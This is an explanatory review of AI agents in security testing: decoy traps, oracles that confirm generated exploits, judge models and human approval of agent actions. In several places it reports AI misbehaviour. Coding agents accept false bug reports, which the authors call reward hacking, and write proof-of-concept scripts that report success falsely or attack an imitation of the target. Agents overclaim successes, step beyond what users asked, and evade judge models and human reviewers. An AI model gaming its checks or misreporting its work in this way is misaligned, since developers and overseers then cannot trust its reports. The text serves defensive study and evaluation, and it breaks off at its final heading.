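Traps may do more to detect attacks than to prevent them. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had a small model try to steal records from a practice service that leaked its access key. The model succeeded in all 20 sessions. It failed in all 20 when the leak was closed, and again in all 20 when a decoy key replaced the real one. The decoy therefore added no measurable protection beyond closing the leak, but it exposed the intruder in 19 sessions. In an earlier trial, where decoys were placed alongside a real leak, another small model ignored them and used the real key. Larger models might behave differently.

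Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran the same attacking agent with and without an explanation of how to recognise common honeypots. With the explanation, correct identifications rose from 19 to 97 percent, and only 0.7 percent of verdicts on the real service were false alarms. The telltale signs appeared about equally often in both conditions, but without the explanation the models didn't interpret them as signs of a decoy. The honeypots were well-known open-source programs and the prompt included the rule for identifying them, so a custom-built decoy should be harder to spot. *Rouxii* also shows that an attacker could disable one of the honeypots and make another give out false data.

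### Authorised testers in the same traps

A trap set for hostile agents can also catch an authorised tester's agent. Pasquini and colleagues have released their method as an open-source defence against hostile agents. If a client installs such a defence and nobody tells the tester, it may compromise the tester's machine, which can hold other clients' secrets. The 12 agents in the June 2026 study are tools that authorised testers use. The researchers could reach sensitive data, such as API keys, in 11 of the 12, and in one they could read the records of earlier tests.

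*Say Shibboleth*, which has the same lead author, classes such counter-attacks as hack-back (attacking the attacker's own systems) and therefore considers them not generally applicable. Traps that only observe or block are much less dangerous to a tester, but they can still spoil a test by wasting the agent's time or cutting off its access. A client can avoid most of these problems by telling the test lead which traps are active and switching off any that counter-attack.

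Even a legitimate agent can set off a trap. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent that already had the correct key found the decoy, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi advises defenders to treat the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and to respond reversibly, such as with a 15-minute block.

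## Proving that a generated attack works

A penetration-testing agent can overlook a successful break-in because the target disguised it. Agents also report attacks that don't work, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Asking for a proof of concept (PoC) helps only if the oracle, the check that decides whether an attack succeeded, can distinguish a working PoC from one that only looks right.

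### Why something has to run the attack

The case for running generated attacks goes roughly as follows:

1. Language models report many vulnerabilities that are not there.
2. People cannot check all of these reports.
3. Reading a PoC does not settle whether it works.
4. Therefore a program has to run the PoC and judge the result.

There is good evidence that models report vulnerabilities that don't exist. In *ANYPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a simple agent search 12 large programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL, for code that resembled previously fixed bugs. The agent wrote about 2,700 reports, from which 121 new, genuine bugs emerged. Most of the other reports described something that was not a bug or repeated an earlier report. A more careful agent would presumably do better, and older tools raise false alarms too. In *ULYSSES*, Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026) tested CodeQL,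 a conventional tool that searches source code for dangerous patterns, on practice programs with known answers. They found that 48 percent of its warnings were right, compared with 54 percent for a scanner based on a language model. Models may be no less accurate than older tools, but they make it very easy to write a convincing report.

Developers have to check the reports they receive. Oke and colleagues report that about a fifth of the submissions to the bug bounty run by curl, a widely used file-transfer library, were incorrect reports generated by AI. The project eventually closed the bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws. People can check large numbers of reports if somebody pays them. Zhao and colleagues cite a campaign in which Anthropic hired six security companies to go through 1,900 possible findings, 97 of which led to fixes. Few volunteer projects could afford that,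 and a single run of OpenAI's kernel pipeline found 948 validated flaws.

AnyPoC, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, reads the relevant code before it tries to write a proof of concept (PoC). On average, this reading accounted for 72 percent of the false reports it rejected. One report claimed that a call in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, broke the rules of the Rust language. AnyPoC rejected the report after comparing two versions of the Rust documentation and finding that the rule had changed. Running the call probably would not have shown whether the report was correct.

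However, a reader can reject a true report by mistake. Of AnyPoC's two versions, the one that rejected more reports after only reading them also discarded more of the true ones. Reading is also much better for finding a false statement in a report than for confirming that an attack works, since an attack with many steps can fail at any of them.

Some flaws can be confirmed without running the program. For example, anyone who reads a public source file can see that it contains a password. A formal proof can also show that no input will trigger a certain flaw, which running the program cannot establish. But such a proof applies to a mathematical description of the program, which may leave out the settings and libraries it uses in practice, and these proofs are generally very difficult for large systems.

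The argument is therefore much stronger for confirming that an attack works than for dismissing a report because nobody could produce a PoC. AnyPoC produced valid PoCs for fewer than two thirds of the reports that researchers knew to be true.

### Scripts that report their own success

The simplest oracle looks for a message that the PoC prints when it succeeds. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable this message is. They asked models to write PoCs for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software. Each PoC was a small program that was supposed to print an agreed marker only after checking that the attack had worked.

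In 116 of 338 runs, the PoC finished normally, printed the marker and passed the system's other checks. The researchers then compared a record of the executed code with the known location of each flaw. Only 65 of the 116 PoCs had reached the vulnerable code. The other 51 (44 percent) had passed the checks without reaching it.

A model can write a script that reports success whatever happens, perhaps by mistake. *ULYSSES* prints an example, a generated attack on a practice website. The script's built-in check reports success whenever the server's reply lacks one particular error message, so an unrelated error page would pass. The mistake did no harm there because a separate oracle determined whether the attack had worked.

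Checking for a side effect is better than trusting a message, but only if the PoC cannot produce the side effect without exploiting the flaw. For some flaws, PoC-Gym suggested that the attack create a file with a fixed name and that the PoC then look for it. An ordinary Java program can create that file without attacking anything, and a file left over from an earlier run would also satisfy the check.

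Gezgin and colleagues tried to prevent false successes by also requiring some PoCs to reach a line of code that static analysis had identified as dangerous. In one of their examples, a database flaw in the JeecgBoot framework, that line was in a filter and logged a warning about a suspected attack, so a PoC could apparently have met the requirement by triggering the filter's warning.

PoCs can also attack the wrong target. A model that cannot make the real program fail may instead write a short imitation that contains the flaw and attack that. *SmartPoC* (2025) describes a similar problem in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A PoC may redefine key functions of the contract it should attack, or add code that makes the check succeed for the wrong reason. SmartPoC uses fixed rules to look for such changes before running the PoC. Experts agreed with about 98 percent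 of the vulnerabilities it confirmed, though the rules can still miss subtle changes.

A more general remedy is to let the model write the attack but keep it away from the target's code and the oracle. The prompt in *Antiproof* (2026) tells an agent to edit only its own proof of concept and to claim success only when a separate script confirms it. A model can ignore an instruction, so file permissions enforce the separation more safely. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) uses them to stop agents from opening the test program that grades their inputs. An agent can only submit an input and read the result.

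### Agents that almost never say no

AnyPoC is designed to either prove a bug report or reject it. The researchers compared it with two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 192 reports about seven of the 12 programs in their study. Half the reports were true, and each half included 48 from the researchers' own bug-finding agent and 48 from other people's entries in the projects' bug trackers. For every report, the agent had to produce a PoC or say that it couldn't, and the researchers checked all the PoCs by hand.

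| Agent | True reports: valid PoC | True reports: invalid PoC | True reports: no PoC | False reports: invalid PoC | False reports: rejected | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 51 | 2 | 92 | 4 | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 6 | 28 | 14 | 82 | $5.02 |
| Codex | 47 | 40 | 9 | 82 | 14 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 4 | 92 | $2.61 |

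The ordinary agents failed to reject 96 and 85 percent of the false reports. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. Training rewards models for results that look successful, so an agent tends to submit a doubtful proof of concept rather than none.

The researchers rejected as invalid any programs that only imitated the target and runs that failed for an unrelated reason. They also rejected PoCs that relied on internal functions or an unrealistic set-up when normal use could have triggered the bug. Such a PoC may reveal a genuine bug, but it tells a developer less about who could trigger it.

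AnyPoC divides the task among several agents built on the same kind of model:

1. An analyser checks the report's factual claims against the code and documentation.
2. A generator writes a PoC and experiments with it. It then has to run the finished version again and save the output, and it may give up at any point.
3. A checker decides what output would prove the bug, copies the PoC into a fresh workspace and runs it there. It cannot see the generator's reasoning, and its instructions are to trust its own run over the saved output.

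The checker also assesses whether a real user or attacker could cause the same situation. One reported bug was a possible overflow when a program cut a 64-bit number down to 32 bits. The checker took a sanitizer error as the expected sign of a real overflow, ran the PoC in several ways and rejected it when no such error appeared.

Of the 87 false reports that AnyPoC rejected, the analyser stopped an average of 62.5, the generator 18 and the checker 6.5. The checker stopped the fewest, but it received only reports that had already passed the other two, and each one it stopped would otherwise have reached a person with a plausible PoC.

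The comparison favours AnyPoC in one respect, because the researchers drew the 48 false reports by their own agent from those that AnyPoC had already rejected and was likely to reject again. But AnyPoC also did much better on the 48 false reports from other people, which are a fairer test. It rejected 40 of them with Claude Code and 47 with Codex, while the ordinary agents rejected 3 and 8 respectively.

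The test also contained a far higher share of true reports than a developer would normally see. If only 50 of 1,000 reports were true and the success rates stayed the same, AnyPoC would produce about 32 valid PoCs in either version, along with about 40 invalid ones with Codex or 140 with Claude Code. A person would still have to review the PoCs, but would have far less to read than the original 1,000 reports.

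Three of the researchers sorted the 2,700 reports with AnyPoC's help. Developers have confirmed 108 of the 121 bugs and adopted 46 of the PoCs as regression tests, which check that a bug has not come back.

Spending more on an ordinary agent does not have the same effect. Two runs of Claude Code cost nearly as much as one run of AnyPoC and produced valid PoCs for 56 reports, while AnyPoC produced them for 62. But the Claude Code runs left people with 366 PoCs to check, compared with 82 from AnyPoC.

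### Crashes caused by the harness

A sanitizer's crash report, unlike a printed message, is not written by the model, but it can still be misleading because the sanitizer monitors the harness along with the code under test. If a harness frees memory and then passes it to a library, the sanitizer may report a serious memory error inside the library, even though the harness caused it.

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, set out what a correct harness must do:

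- It must have no bugs of its own, such as data left over from the previous input.
- It must call the library's functions in the required order and with valid arguments.
- It should use the library's public functions, because internal ones may skip checks that an attacker's input would have to pass.
- It should test code that handles untrusted data and could plausibly contain a memory error.

The researchers warn that earlier generators have produced false crashes at rates of up to 94 percent. That figure comes from NEXZZER, a 2025 fuzzing tool that does not use a language model. It classed 93.96 percent of its 7,291 crashes as misuse of the library and filtered them out, so they need not have reached developers. NEXZZER is an extreme case, as the other tools in the researchers' comparison had rates of 5 to 53 percent. But tools that use language models can also have high rates. With CKGFuzzer,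 for example, misuse of the library caused 84.4 percent of 199 crashes.

Harnesses written by people contain the same mistakes. The researchers built QuartetFuzz, a system of agents that checks and writes harnesses, and had it examine 586 harnesses from 70 projects in OSS-Fuzz. Experienced developers had written these harnesses, and Google's servers had run them for years. For about $720, QuartetFuzz found 53 violations of the first two principles, of which maintainers have confirmed 45 and fixed 35. It did not apply the other two principles, since a library's own developers may have good reasons to test internal functions.

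Fourteen of the violations caused false crashes. Others caused a harness to test very little. One harness for HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, read the memory address of its input instead of the input itself. Adding one character fixed the harness and increased its code coverage 29-fold. Harness mistakes can also hide real flaws. After the researchers corrected the order of calls in a harness for OpenSSL, it exposed a memory error that had been in the library for over 25 years.

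QuartetFuzz also generated 115 new harnesses for 23 projects. Before the real fuzzing began, it tested the harnesses with inputs designed to break them. Testing produced 81 crashes, and QuartetFuzz traced 44 to the harnesses and 37 to the libraries. After finding five more bugs with better starting inputs, the researchers sent developers 42 reports. Developers confirmed or fixed 29, rejected two, and had not yet answered 11. The researchers counted these 11 as correct in their published false-positive rate of 4.8 percent. The rate was 6.5 percent among the reports that developers had answered.

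Running a harness does not reveal every fault in it. QuartetFuzz checks whether a harness calls the real library or a copy written into the harness itself. No single test input can show this, so the agent has to read the code. A reviewer would have to do the same for a proof of concept that attacks its own imitation of the target.

False crashes have made some maintainers wary. When Sheng, Chen and colleagues offered AI-generated harnesses and bug reports to 50 OSS-Fuzz projects, 58 percent never replied. The replies ranged from receptive (24 percent) to refusal (10 percent). The main worry was that automated tools had already sent many convincing reports of crashes that the harness itself had caused. The lack of replies is harder to interpret, because maintainers ignore messages for many reasons.

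### What a crash can prove

A crash oracle can easily be made stricter. FuzzingBrain-Bench, which tests how many different ways models can crash real software, does not count crashes inside the harness. It runs each input three times and counts it only if all three runs crash with the same signature, which consists of the error type and the names of up to three functions involved.

These rules remove accidents, but they also reject some real flaws. In one case, an input made a function call itself until the program ran out of memory for further calls. The program crashed every time, but at different points in the cycle, so the benchmark did not count it. A signature also doesn't identify the underlying bug, because one bug can produce several signatures if an input can reach it by different paths.

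CyberGym compares the program before and after a fix, which ties the crash more closely to a particular flaw. But this method depends on the fix being complete, and it doesn't count other flaws a model finds. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues left the fixed versions out of their benchmark for these reasons.

Many bugs don't cause a crash. AnyPoC found a mistake in Firefox's JavaScript engine that slowed certain calculations but didn't change their results, so a sanitizer would have reported nothing. Its proof of concept demonstrated the bug by timing two nearly identical loops, which took 165 and 5 milliseconds.

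### Captured flags

To prove that an exploit works, an evaluator can put a secret, called a flag, where only a successful attacker should be able to read it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. Each target generates its own flag, and reading it requires privileges that the agent doesn't have.

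A captured flag is good evidence that the agent broke in, but it doesn't show which flaw the agent used. The researchers therefore had other agents read the record of every successful attack and judge whether it had used the intended vulnerability.

| Model | Flags captured | With the intended flaw | By another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
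| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Agents that took another route had usually found a more useful flaw close to the intended one. Less often, an agent decided that it couldn't exploit the intended flaw and searched the program for new ones, in a few cases by fuzzing it. These attacks show impressive skill, but they would mislead a developer who wanted to know how dangerous a particular flaw was, because the flag would appear to confirm an exploit that doesn't exist.

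On 58 attacks that human experts had labelled, GPT-5.5 as judge agreed with the experts every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times. In both of its errors, Opus 4.6 counted an attack on an unrelated bug as an attack on the intended flaw. Opus 4.6 was the only judge for the results from Mythos Preview and from Opus 4.6 itself, so those two models' counts of attacks on the intended flaw may be slightly too high.

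The result also depends on the target's defences. The main test turned off standard ones, such as the random placement of code and data in memory. With defences on, Mythos Preview solved 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved without them, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. Both models had two hours per task. Newer models do better. Mythos Preview's 157 successes were 17.5 percent of the tasks, while GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5 percent.

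### Observed effects

Oke and colleagues extend the idea of a flag to other kinds of damage. Their system, Ulysses, attacks web applications and recognises eight effects:

- reading a protected file
- creating a file
- reading a database
- changing a database
- logging in without permission
- gaining an administrator's rights
- sending data out
- running commands on the server

An oracle separate from the agent runs a specific check for each effect. To prove that it can read files, the agent must return the contents of a planted secret file. To prove that it can change the database, it must set a particular entry to a particular value. If the attack sends data out or runs commands, the target itself must contact a listener, a program that waits for connections. The agent cannot fake this contact because it runs on a different machine and network rules stop it from reaching the listener.

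When agents judged their own attacks on the practice programs, only 42 percent of the successes they claimed were real. For a simpler agent with the same tools, the figure was 19 percent. The researchers report 100 percent for the oracle, "by construction", because Ulysses counts an attack only if the oracle has detected its effect. The 100 percent therefore follows from the definition and does not measure the oracle's accuracy.

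Ulysses proved 10 of 25 real vulnerabilities when given the public description of each flaw, and 4 of 25 when given only the source code and the running application. The vulnerabilities it failed to prove were also real, so the oracle's strictness does not make the system good at finding attacks. Both results come from a single run per target.

An effect, like a flag, does not identify its cause, so when Ulysses has a description of the flaw, it also checks that the successful request went to the right part of the application and used the right kind of input. The oracle does not cover memory errors or attacks that make a service unavailable. It also misses cross-site scripting, in which a website delivers an attacker's script to another visitor's browser, because the effect does not appear on the server.

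### Proof without damage

A planted secret lets a tester prove access without touching anything valuable. Suppose the image viewer described earlier has a flaw that would let an attacker use a malicious image to read private files. The tester puts a file containing a random token in a folder that the viewer should never open for a stranger. If the exploit returns the token, the tester knows that the exploit can read from that folder. In a database, a made-up customer record can serve the same purpose, and the tester can also prove that the exploit can change data by altering only that record.

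The token must be hard to guess, new for every run and absent from everything the agent may legitimately read. A token of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 16³² (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values, too many to guess. A fixed word would be much weaker evidence, because the model might get it from the instructions or an earlier run. The oracle should compare the tokens itself and return only whether they match.

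The token's location determines what reading it proves. In the viewer's case, it shows that an attacker can read one folder with the viewer's permissions, but not that the attacker could change files, run commands or reach another user's data. If a tester plants the token in a badly protected folder, reading it may prove only that the folder's protection was weak. ExploitGym's flags prove more because its targets are set up so that an agent has to run unauthorised code to read one.

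A token also cannot prove that an attack works if the attack's only effect is to stop a service, because the attack returns nothing. The harmless way to demonstrate such a flaw is to crash a disposable copy of the service.

An attack can do damage even when the marker used to prove it works is harmless. An exploit that reads the token by corrupting the viewer's memory may crash the viewer or damage a file it has open. The oracle would still report success, because it checks only the token.

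## Reviewing generated material before it runs

A test or exploit can do damage even when its oracle reports success, so generated material also needs screening before it runs. Static analysis, a second language model or a person can do this. In published trials, all three missed a good deal of harmful code, and some of the highest miss rates were among people responding to approval prompts.

### Static analysis

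Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. A pattern scanner looks for kinds of code that its developers consider risky, such as a shell command built from unchecked input. Taint analysis follows data through the program and warns if, for example, the contents of a password file can reach a function that sends data over the network. These tools usually finish in seconds, and a comment claiming that the code is safe has no effect on them.

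Many effects of generated code depend on where it runs. A test that deletes a folder has the same text on a disposable machine as on a developer's laptop. An analyser can find the deletion, but it can't tell whether the folder exists, what it holds or where the links inside it lead. Code scanners also tend to skip data files, and tests come with a lot of data. In 2024 an attacker hid part of a backdoor for xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, as encoded data in test files. An engineer found it by chance while investigating slow logins, as Yang, Lee and colleagues recount in *CyberDual* (2026).

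A program's text also doesn't show why it does something. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 popular legitimate packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. Both kinds of package call the same operating-system functions, because a function that starts a build script can also give an attacker control of the machine. When run as a static analyser, Packj flagged any package that used such functions. It caught 98.7 percent of the malicious packages but also flagged 6,234 of the legitimate ones, or 86 percent. GENIE, which flagged packages only on much stronger evidence of theft, raised almost no false alarms but missed more than half of the malware. GuardDog, the best of the conventional tools, caught 89.9 percent of the malware, and 97 percent of its alarms were correct.

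GuardDog would probably do worse on generated security tests than on the malicious packages in the paper. Four fifths of those packages made no attempt to evade detection, and about two thirds collected data and sent it out. An authorised exploit may do exactly what malware does. Code that checks its environment before acting was among the hardest to detect. The paper gives its average detection rate as 39.5 percent in one place and 51.7 percent in another.

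### A second model as judge

A language model can also check whether code fits its purpose. For example, it can flag an image parser test that reads a password file, even without a rule that mentions image parsers.

Munir and colleagues, who planted insecure instructions in code comments, also measured how well automated screens caught the resulting vulnerable code. They compared a pattern scanner (Bandit), a taint analyser, and a small language model used as a judge (Phi-3).

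| Screen | Vulnerable completions missed | Missed when the screen had no say in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Taint analysis | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| Phi-3 as judge | 29.0% | 32.1% |
| All three together | 21.6% | 25.5% |

The strongest single screen missed about a third, and the conventional analysers missed two thirds or more. Adding both analysers to the judge reduced the misses by only about seven percentage points.

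The study's labels came from its own five detectors rather than from people. A flaw that all five missed does not appear in the table, and a false alarm by one counts as a miss for the others, so the true miss rates could be higher or lower. The study also measured vulnerable code rather than malicious tests. An unchecked database query in a web function becomes dangerous when strangers can use the function, but a malicious test does its harm while it runs and may contain none of the weaknesses these detectors look for.

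How a team sets up the model that reviews code can matter as much as which model it uses. Guo and colleagues ran two malware detectors on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI had the model judge each package from its code alone and then challenge its own conclusions, and it caught 44.4 percent of the malicious packages. IntelGuard gave the model similar examples of known malware for comparison. It caught 93.8 percent, and 98 percent of the packages it flagged were malicious.

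Yang and colleagues tested stronger reviewers that could run code as well as read it. Attacking agents hid memory errors in maintenance work on 14 open-source libraries. The study counted an attack as caught if the attacker's proof of concept no longer worked on the code after review. Of 1,088 working attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88 percent and GPT-6-Sol caught 91 percent. The reviewers tended to miss attacks in code they had not read or had not run. A reviewer from a second vendor caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer had missed, and only 28 attacks got past all three reviewers.

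The judges did worse when they also saw irrelevant material. Sonnet 5 caught 90 percent of 143 attacks when it saw only the edited changes and those that depended on them, but 80 percent when it saw the whole recent history. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) reports a larger drop, from 50–60 percent when AI reviewers examined proposed changes one at a time to 16–22 percent when they examined a long series together. Both studies concern flaws hidden in software rather than generated tests, but they suggest giving a judge one test at a time, with only the code it needs.

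A judging model reads much of the same hostile text as the model it checks, so a false comment that convinces the first model that a test must upload a settings file may convince the judge too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a partial remedy. Before the company's coding agent runs a potentially harmful command, a judging model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and all tool output, where a stranger's instructions would normally appear. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge examines the script, so any hostile text the agent copied into it still reaches the judge.

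Withholding this material improved the judge's performance on actions that went beyond the user's request. But if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, a judge without the material can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. The judge for OpenAI's coding agent receives the planned action and recent context, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. That context may help in such cases, but it may also contain hostile text.

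In tests of the full system, Anthropic's judge wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorised. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

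Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation that gives some idea of how much a judge model helps against prompt injection. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when OpenAI's agent had full access and 5.83 percent of the time when a second model reviewed its requests. The reviewed mode also confines the agent to a sandbox, which may account for some of the reduction. The evaluation provides little evidence about Anthropic's own judge, because attacks on the Claude models almost never succeeded even without it.

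### An illustration with 1,000 tests

Suppose a model generates 1,000 tests, 20 of them harmful, and a screen catches two thirds of the harmful tests and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. These numbers are invented, except that the one-third miss rate is close to that of the best screen in Munir and colleagues' study.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tests | 13 | 7 | 20 |
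| Harmless tests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 62 | 938 | 1,000 |

About seven harmful tests pass the screen, and only 13 of its 62 flags are correct. Most flags are wrong because harmless tests outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the screen would flag only four harmless tests and about three in four flags would be correct, but the same seven harmful tests would still pass.

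A second screen that catches two thirds of problems would leave two or three of the remaining seven, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first screen's. In Munir and colleagues' study, the two conventional analysers together caught only about a quarter of what the judge had missed. At that rate, about five of the seven would remain.

### Human approval

Somebody has to decide what to do with the 62 flagged tests. A person may know things that aren't in the code, such as which folder holds the only copy of the holiday photos or whether a customer has agreed to a test. But a person approving a command usually sees only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a set-up script looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

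Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97 percent. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented, so they do object when they have something substantial to consider.

A controlled trial gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. They rejected about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

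Anthropic's judging model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that the model allowed. They may have been careless because none of their own files were at risk, and Anthropic published the results to justify making automatic review the default in its product. Even so, any bias seems unlikely to be large enough to reverse the comparison.

The decline during sessions fits what researchers call approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading after many similar requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A user may answer five questions a day carefully, but learns to click through them when there are five hundred.

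Some users avoid permission prompts. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command that begins with "python". Such a rule lets almost any generated Python test run without approval, even though a Python script can delete files or send data.

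Developers' own accounts are somewhat more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions, allowing more than one answer. Of these practitioners, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent that they skim them and 20.6 percent that they approve by default.

Developers who review generated code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving agent actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve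 actions without close review than those who did not (70 against 43 percent). The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect warnings alone to help much.

Asking people to set rules in advance may not help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes did more than its user had asked. They let through about 40 percent of the excessive actions when the agent requested approval for every action, and about 60 percent when they set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests.

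People also miss harmful code when they can see the code itself. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 professional developers on three programming tasks. Those who used a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description accepted the poisoned code in 70 to 90 percent of instances. In *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), 17 of 21 participants with programming and security experience did not notice vulnerabilities that an attacker had inserted into ChatGPT's code. Both trials were small. They also used vulnerable application code, so they don't directly measure how well people spot a harmful test.

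Reviewers may now give code less attention than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human review comments in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent on others. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add.

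Most of this evidence is against asking people to approve many small actions in a row. It is weaker against careful review of a few important ones, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A team could let harmless-looking tests run in isolation and carefully review those that need a credential or contact another machine.

### What a reviewer should see

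Salerno and colleagues found that 31.8 percent of practitioners check which file a request names and 25.2 percent focus on the command or title. The researchers recommend that permission systems also show what an action will do, whether the user can reverse it and whether it fits the task.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Files read, changed or deleted | Deletes one temporary folder that the test created, given by its full path; no links lead out of it |
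| Addresses contacted | None |
| Privileges and credentials | An ordinary user account, with no access to cloud storage |
| Software installed | None |
| Where it will run | A disposable copy of the project |
| Way to undo it | Discard the copy |
| Provenance | Written by a named model from the project's code and a stranger's bug report |

A short summary of a generated test lets a reviewer reject it at a glance if it would touch the home directory or use a live credential. The summary should not rely on the model's own description of the test, because the model may be mistaken or following hostile instructions. An analyser can fill in some fields, and a trial run on a disposable copy of the system can fill in more by recording which files the test touched and which addresses it tried to reach. The record covers only that run, and the test may behave differently elsewhere.

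Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. This may be because careful developers check both diffs and commands. Still, a diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check, and a list of the files an action affects would do the same.

The provenance field should name the model and version, the person who made the request, and every outside source in the model's context. A reviewer can then check more carefully any test whose context included a stranger's text. If a bug report later turns out to be hostile, the team can also find every test that a model wrote from it. Many teams don't keep the records this requires, since only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

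### A written scope

A reviewer can check a written scope to see whether the owner of a system has agreed to an attack on it, which even a complete summary doesn't show. For a penetration test, the scope should list the permitted machines, addresses and accounts, the dates, and the effects the tester may cause. For example, the tester may be allowed to read a planted record but not to change a real one or stop the service. The scope should also name someone who can answer questions or halt the test.

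The scope of a security test works best as a list of permitted targets that software can enforce, with everything else forbidden. A program can then check each address in a generated exploit against the list before the exploit runs, so a reviewer doesn't have to spot a wrong digit that would direct the exploit at someone else's server. Developers can use the same method for ordinary tests, where the list may contain only the project folder and a test database.

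Anthropic's judging model uses a similar boundary. By default it treats only the agent's current project as trusted, and users can add their own servers and storage. It treats steps the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user approves them. A security team would need to adapt rules like these, because the standard ones also block an agent from running code copied from outside projects or searching for usable credentials, which a penetration test may require.

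The agent should be able to read the scope but not change it. Otherwise it might read on the target's website that the client has added another server, and update the scope. Changes should come from the client or the test lead through a separate channel.

### Storing and deleting payloads

A payload can outlast the test it was written for. Months later, a coding agent may read hidden instructions that testers wrote for a different system, or a file manager may open a malicious image to draw a thumbnail.

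Teams should keep payloads apart from ordinary test data, in a place that coding agents, search tools and automatic previews don't read by default. A locked archive prevents most accidental opening. Each payload needs a plain-language label that states what it does, which program and version it affects, who made it and for which authorised test, where it may run, and when to delete it. The label should appear inside the file and also in the file name or a separate record, so that people and agents can read it before they open the payload.

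An agent may ignore labels, as CAI did, so they do not replace access controls. An agent that does not need the payload store should not have permission to read it.

Developers must keep some payloads for years as regression tests. A reduced version that triggers the flaw without causing further damage is usually enough, and the team can then delete the full exploit.

A team that deletes a payload also has to delete its copies, which may remain in the project's version history, in backups, in an agent's memory or in a log that later enters another model's context. Public copies are even harder to remove. After npm had taken down malicious packages, Guo and colleagues recovered 4,547 versions of them from mirrors, which are copies of the library kept by other organisations. If a digital fingerprint of each payload is stored with its label, a team can search for exact copies without opening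 them, though this won't find a version that an agent has rewritten.

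## Isolating the run

Screening keeps many, but not all, harmful tests from running. How much damage the rest can do depends on where they run. A test can't delete photos that aren't on its machine or send out a password it can't read, whether it is a badly written cleanup script or a planted attack.

### Untrusted by default

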